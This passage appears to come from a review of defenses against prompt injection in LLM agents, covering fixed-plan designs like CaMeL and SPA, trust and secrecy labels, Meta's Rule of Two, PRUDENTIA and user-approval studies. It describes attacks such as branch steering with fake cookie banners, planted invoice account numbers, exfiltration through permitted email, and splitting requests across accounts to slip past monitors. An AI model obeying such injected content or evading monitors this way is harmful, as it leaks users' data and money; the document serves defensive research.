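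Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested the effect of hiding earlier results from the planning model. SPA's planner receives a description of each stored result, such as its type and subject, but not the contents. SPA completed 62.5% of tasks spread over several requests, compared with 65.9% when the planner could read the contents. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with the contents hidden and 0.6% with them visible. Both overall differences are small, and Girrens and Wang say that their attack hardly tests planted memories. In banking tasks, however, hiding the contents lowered completion much more, from 81.3% to 56.2%.

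A fresh context can also remove useful warnings, as it did when Ash obeyed the impostor in a new channel.

### Planning before reading

SPA belongs to a family of designs in which the agent writes its whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted, so a web page it reads later can't add steps to the plan. The best known is CaMeL (2025). As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model turns the request into a plan, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data. An ordinary program then carries out the plan and checks where each value came from before every tool call.

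The same source reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, while task performance remained comparable. Kolluri and colleagues report a larger loss from such designs, up to 30% of task completion on the same benchmark.

The overhead rises when the agent has to operate a screen, because the plan is written before the screen's contents are known. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for every situation it could predict, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

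In the headline result, the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models when allowed five attempts. This figure is based on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt.

A fixed plan also leaves attackers one opening, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker can't add an action but can supply false information that leads the agent down a branch already in the plan. For example, if the plan says to close a cookie banner when one appears, an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner can get the agent to click on it. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, but some attacks got past both checks.

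### Labels that stay with the data

An agent that follows a fixed plan can also pay the wrong person. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it, and the money goes to the attacker even though every step of the plan is correct.

To prevent this, SPA gives every value two labels, one for how secret it is and one for how far to trust its source. If the agent computes a result from values a and b, the result inherits the stricter label in each respect:

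label(result) = (higher secrecy of a and b, lower trust of a and b)

A summary of a stranger's email is therefore as untrusted as the email. The labels stay with the data in memory, so the payment tool can reject Monday's account number on Tuesday. Unlike the source record in Forcepoint's scenario, the label works even if the model never sees it, because a program enforces it.

Girrens and Wang ran the fixed-plan agent with and without these checks, on a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

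| Test | Tasks completed, no labels | Tasks completed, labels | Attacks successful, no labels | Attacks successful, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In this test, labels cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented almost no attacks, because hardly any attacks succeeded without them. The test understates the value of labels. The attack mainly tried to make the agent take extra actions, which a fixed plan already blocks, while labels are meant for cases like the false account number. Every version tested had a fixed plan, so the study doesn't show how an ordinary agent on the same model would have done.

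However, the labels also block useful work. With labels on, about 53% of single-request runs stopped at the label check, usually because the task needed outside data to carry out an action. Girrens and Wang suggest separate trust requirements for each field, so that an untrusted email could supply the text of a calendar entry but not the guest list.

### Withdrawing permissions

A simpler limit takes away an agent's tools once it has read something untrusted. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three abilities in one session:

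- to process untrusted input
- to access private data or sensitive systems
- to change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to the user's inbox therefore must not send messages freely. It has to get approval or write only to trusted recipients. Permissions can also change during a session. An agent may research on the open web and then switch to internal systems if it loses its ability to communicate and can't regain it in that session.

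This rule deals with accumulation more directly than any monitor does. The agent loses the permission at the first untrusted message, so later ones make no difference. Meta treats a fresh context as a new session, but that is safe only if the agent's saved notes also contain nothing untrusted. Meta gives no measurements of the rule's effectiveness or drawbacks.

Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft tested a finer version called PRUDENTIA. It hides untrusted text from the main model until the model requests it. Once the model has read the text, actions with consequences need the user's approval, unless the user has confirmed that the text is trustworthy. On simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, none of the 84 attacks diverted the agent on any of four models. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. But the user's only tasks were to post a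 comment or upvote a post, so PRUDENTIA never had to read the dangerous text.

AgentDojo is a better test of usefulness because many of its tasks depend on outside text. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone. An agent that had to ask before every action with consequences, as is common in current products, completed 24.3% without asking. The external limits therefore gave the agent more freedom than that practice did. The researchers assumed that users would stop any attack that reached them for approval, which is doubtful.

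### Asking the user

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's own rules. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
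| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People who saw a short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Descriptions with more information lowered that share but took longer to read. Stating the combined effect lowered it further, though that difference could be due to chance. With the best version, people still approved about a quarter of unsafe actions. If an attacker could trigger three such requests, each with the same independent chance of approval, at least one would be approved 56% of the time.

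Real users probably do worse, because they rarely see an attack and have little reason to stay alert. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, not growing trust. A product that treats ten approvals as permission for an eleventh action could therefore become easier to exploit over time, even if its model doesn't.

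Asking users for approval less often should make each request more noticeable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that confining Claude Code to a restricted environment reduced its requests by 84%. PRUDENTIA can ask a user to vouch once for an email that lists ten jobs, instead of approving each job. This avoids nine interruptions, but a user who misses an eleventh instruction hidden in the email has vouched for that too.

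Confirmation also fails when the agent asks about the right action but has already filled in the wrong value, as in the Princeton-led tests of payments. If the request is only "Pay the supplier £4,000?", the user can't see that the account number is wrong. It would help to show that the number came from Monday's email and that the user has never paid that account. The program would have to take this information from its own records, because a manipulated agent might describe the account as the usual one.

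### Lost work, divided tasks and permitted harm

The figures on lost usefulness are a strong objection to applying strict limits everywhere, but a weaker one to applying them to a few dangerous tools. An agent that summarizes news can be allowed to read anything if it has no private data and can't send anything. PRUDENTIA's results also suggest that agents lose less usefulness when they can plan around the rules. But some useful jobs require acting on outside information, such as paying an invoice using the details on it. For those jobs, someone has to decide which sources to trust, however the models are arranged.

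Dividing a task across sessions or accounts defeats most monitors, because their running scores reset to zero in each new conversation. A company could instead limit access to the resource it wants to protect. Suppose an attacker uses 50 accounts to request 20 customer records each. Every request looks small, but a cap of 100 records a day for the whole database stops the attack after five accounts. However, an attacker could use up the cap on purpose to lock out honest users, or stay below it for months. The monitors described above score single conversations or runs, so their results don't show how well they would link requests across sessions or accounts.

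Harm can also come from actions that the rules allow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and only the file's history reveals the problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent may send email, an injection can make it put private data in a plausible message.

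Separating the planner from untrusted text doesn't prevent this by itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that was already part of the plan. Secrecy labels that show who may read the notes can stop the reply. Labels don't help when the harm lies in what a message means. An email with no secrets can still mislead a customer, and a person or a model has to judge whether it does.

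### One email agent

An agent that handles a small company's mail might read messages from strangers, look up customer records, save notes, answer questions and prepare payments. It would need all three abilities in Meta's rule, so the company would have to split the work or supervise it.

| Route of attack | Limit that stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One email orders the agent to forward the inbox | A plan fixed before the agent reads the email | False information selects a harmful branch of the plan |
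| Twenty friendly emails lead up to the same request | A fresh context for each email, and no free use of the send tool after reading | A person approves the message out of habit |
| A note saved on Monday changes a payment on Tuesday | A trust label that stays with the note | The user vouches for the note without checking |
| An invoice contains the attacker's account number | A rule that accounts must come from the user or an approved list | Someone adds the false account to the list |
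| Many accounts each ask for a few customer records | A daily cap on the whole database | The attacker stays below the cap |
| A reply to a customer contains another customer's data | A secrecy label that names the permitted readers | Someone labels the data wrongly |

A running score would give the company an extra warning about the friendly emails, but the company shouldn't rely on it to stop them, because polite messages may score close to zero.

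The company could have a quarantined model draft the reply to a customer, with access only to that customer's message and record. An ordinary program would then set the recipient to the address on file. A manipulative email couldn't expose other customers' data or redirect the reply, but it could still distort the draft, for example by getting the model to promise a refund the company doesn't owe. The program could hold back any reply that mentions a refund, but a member of staff would have to decide whether the company owes it.
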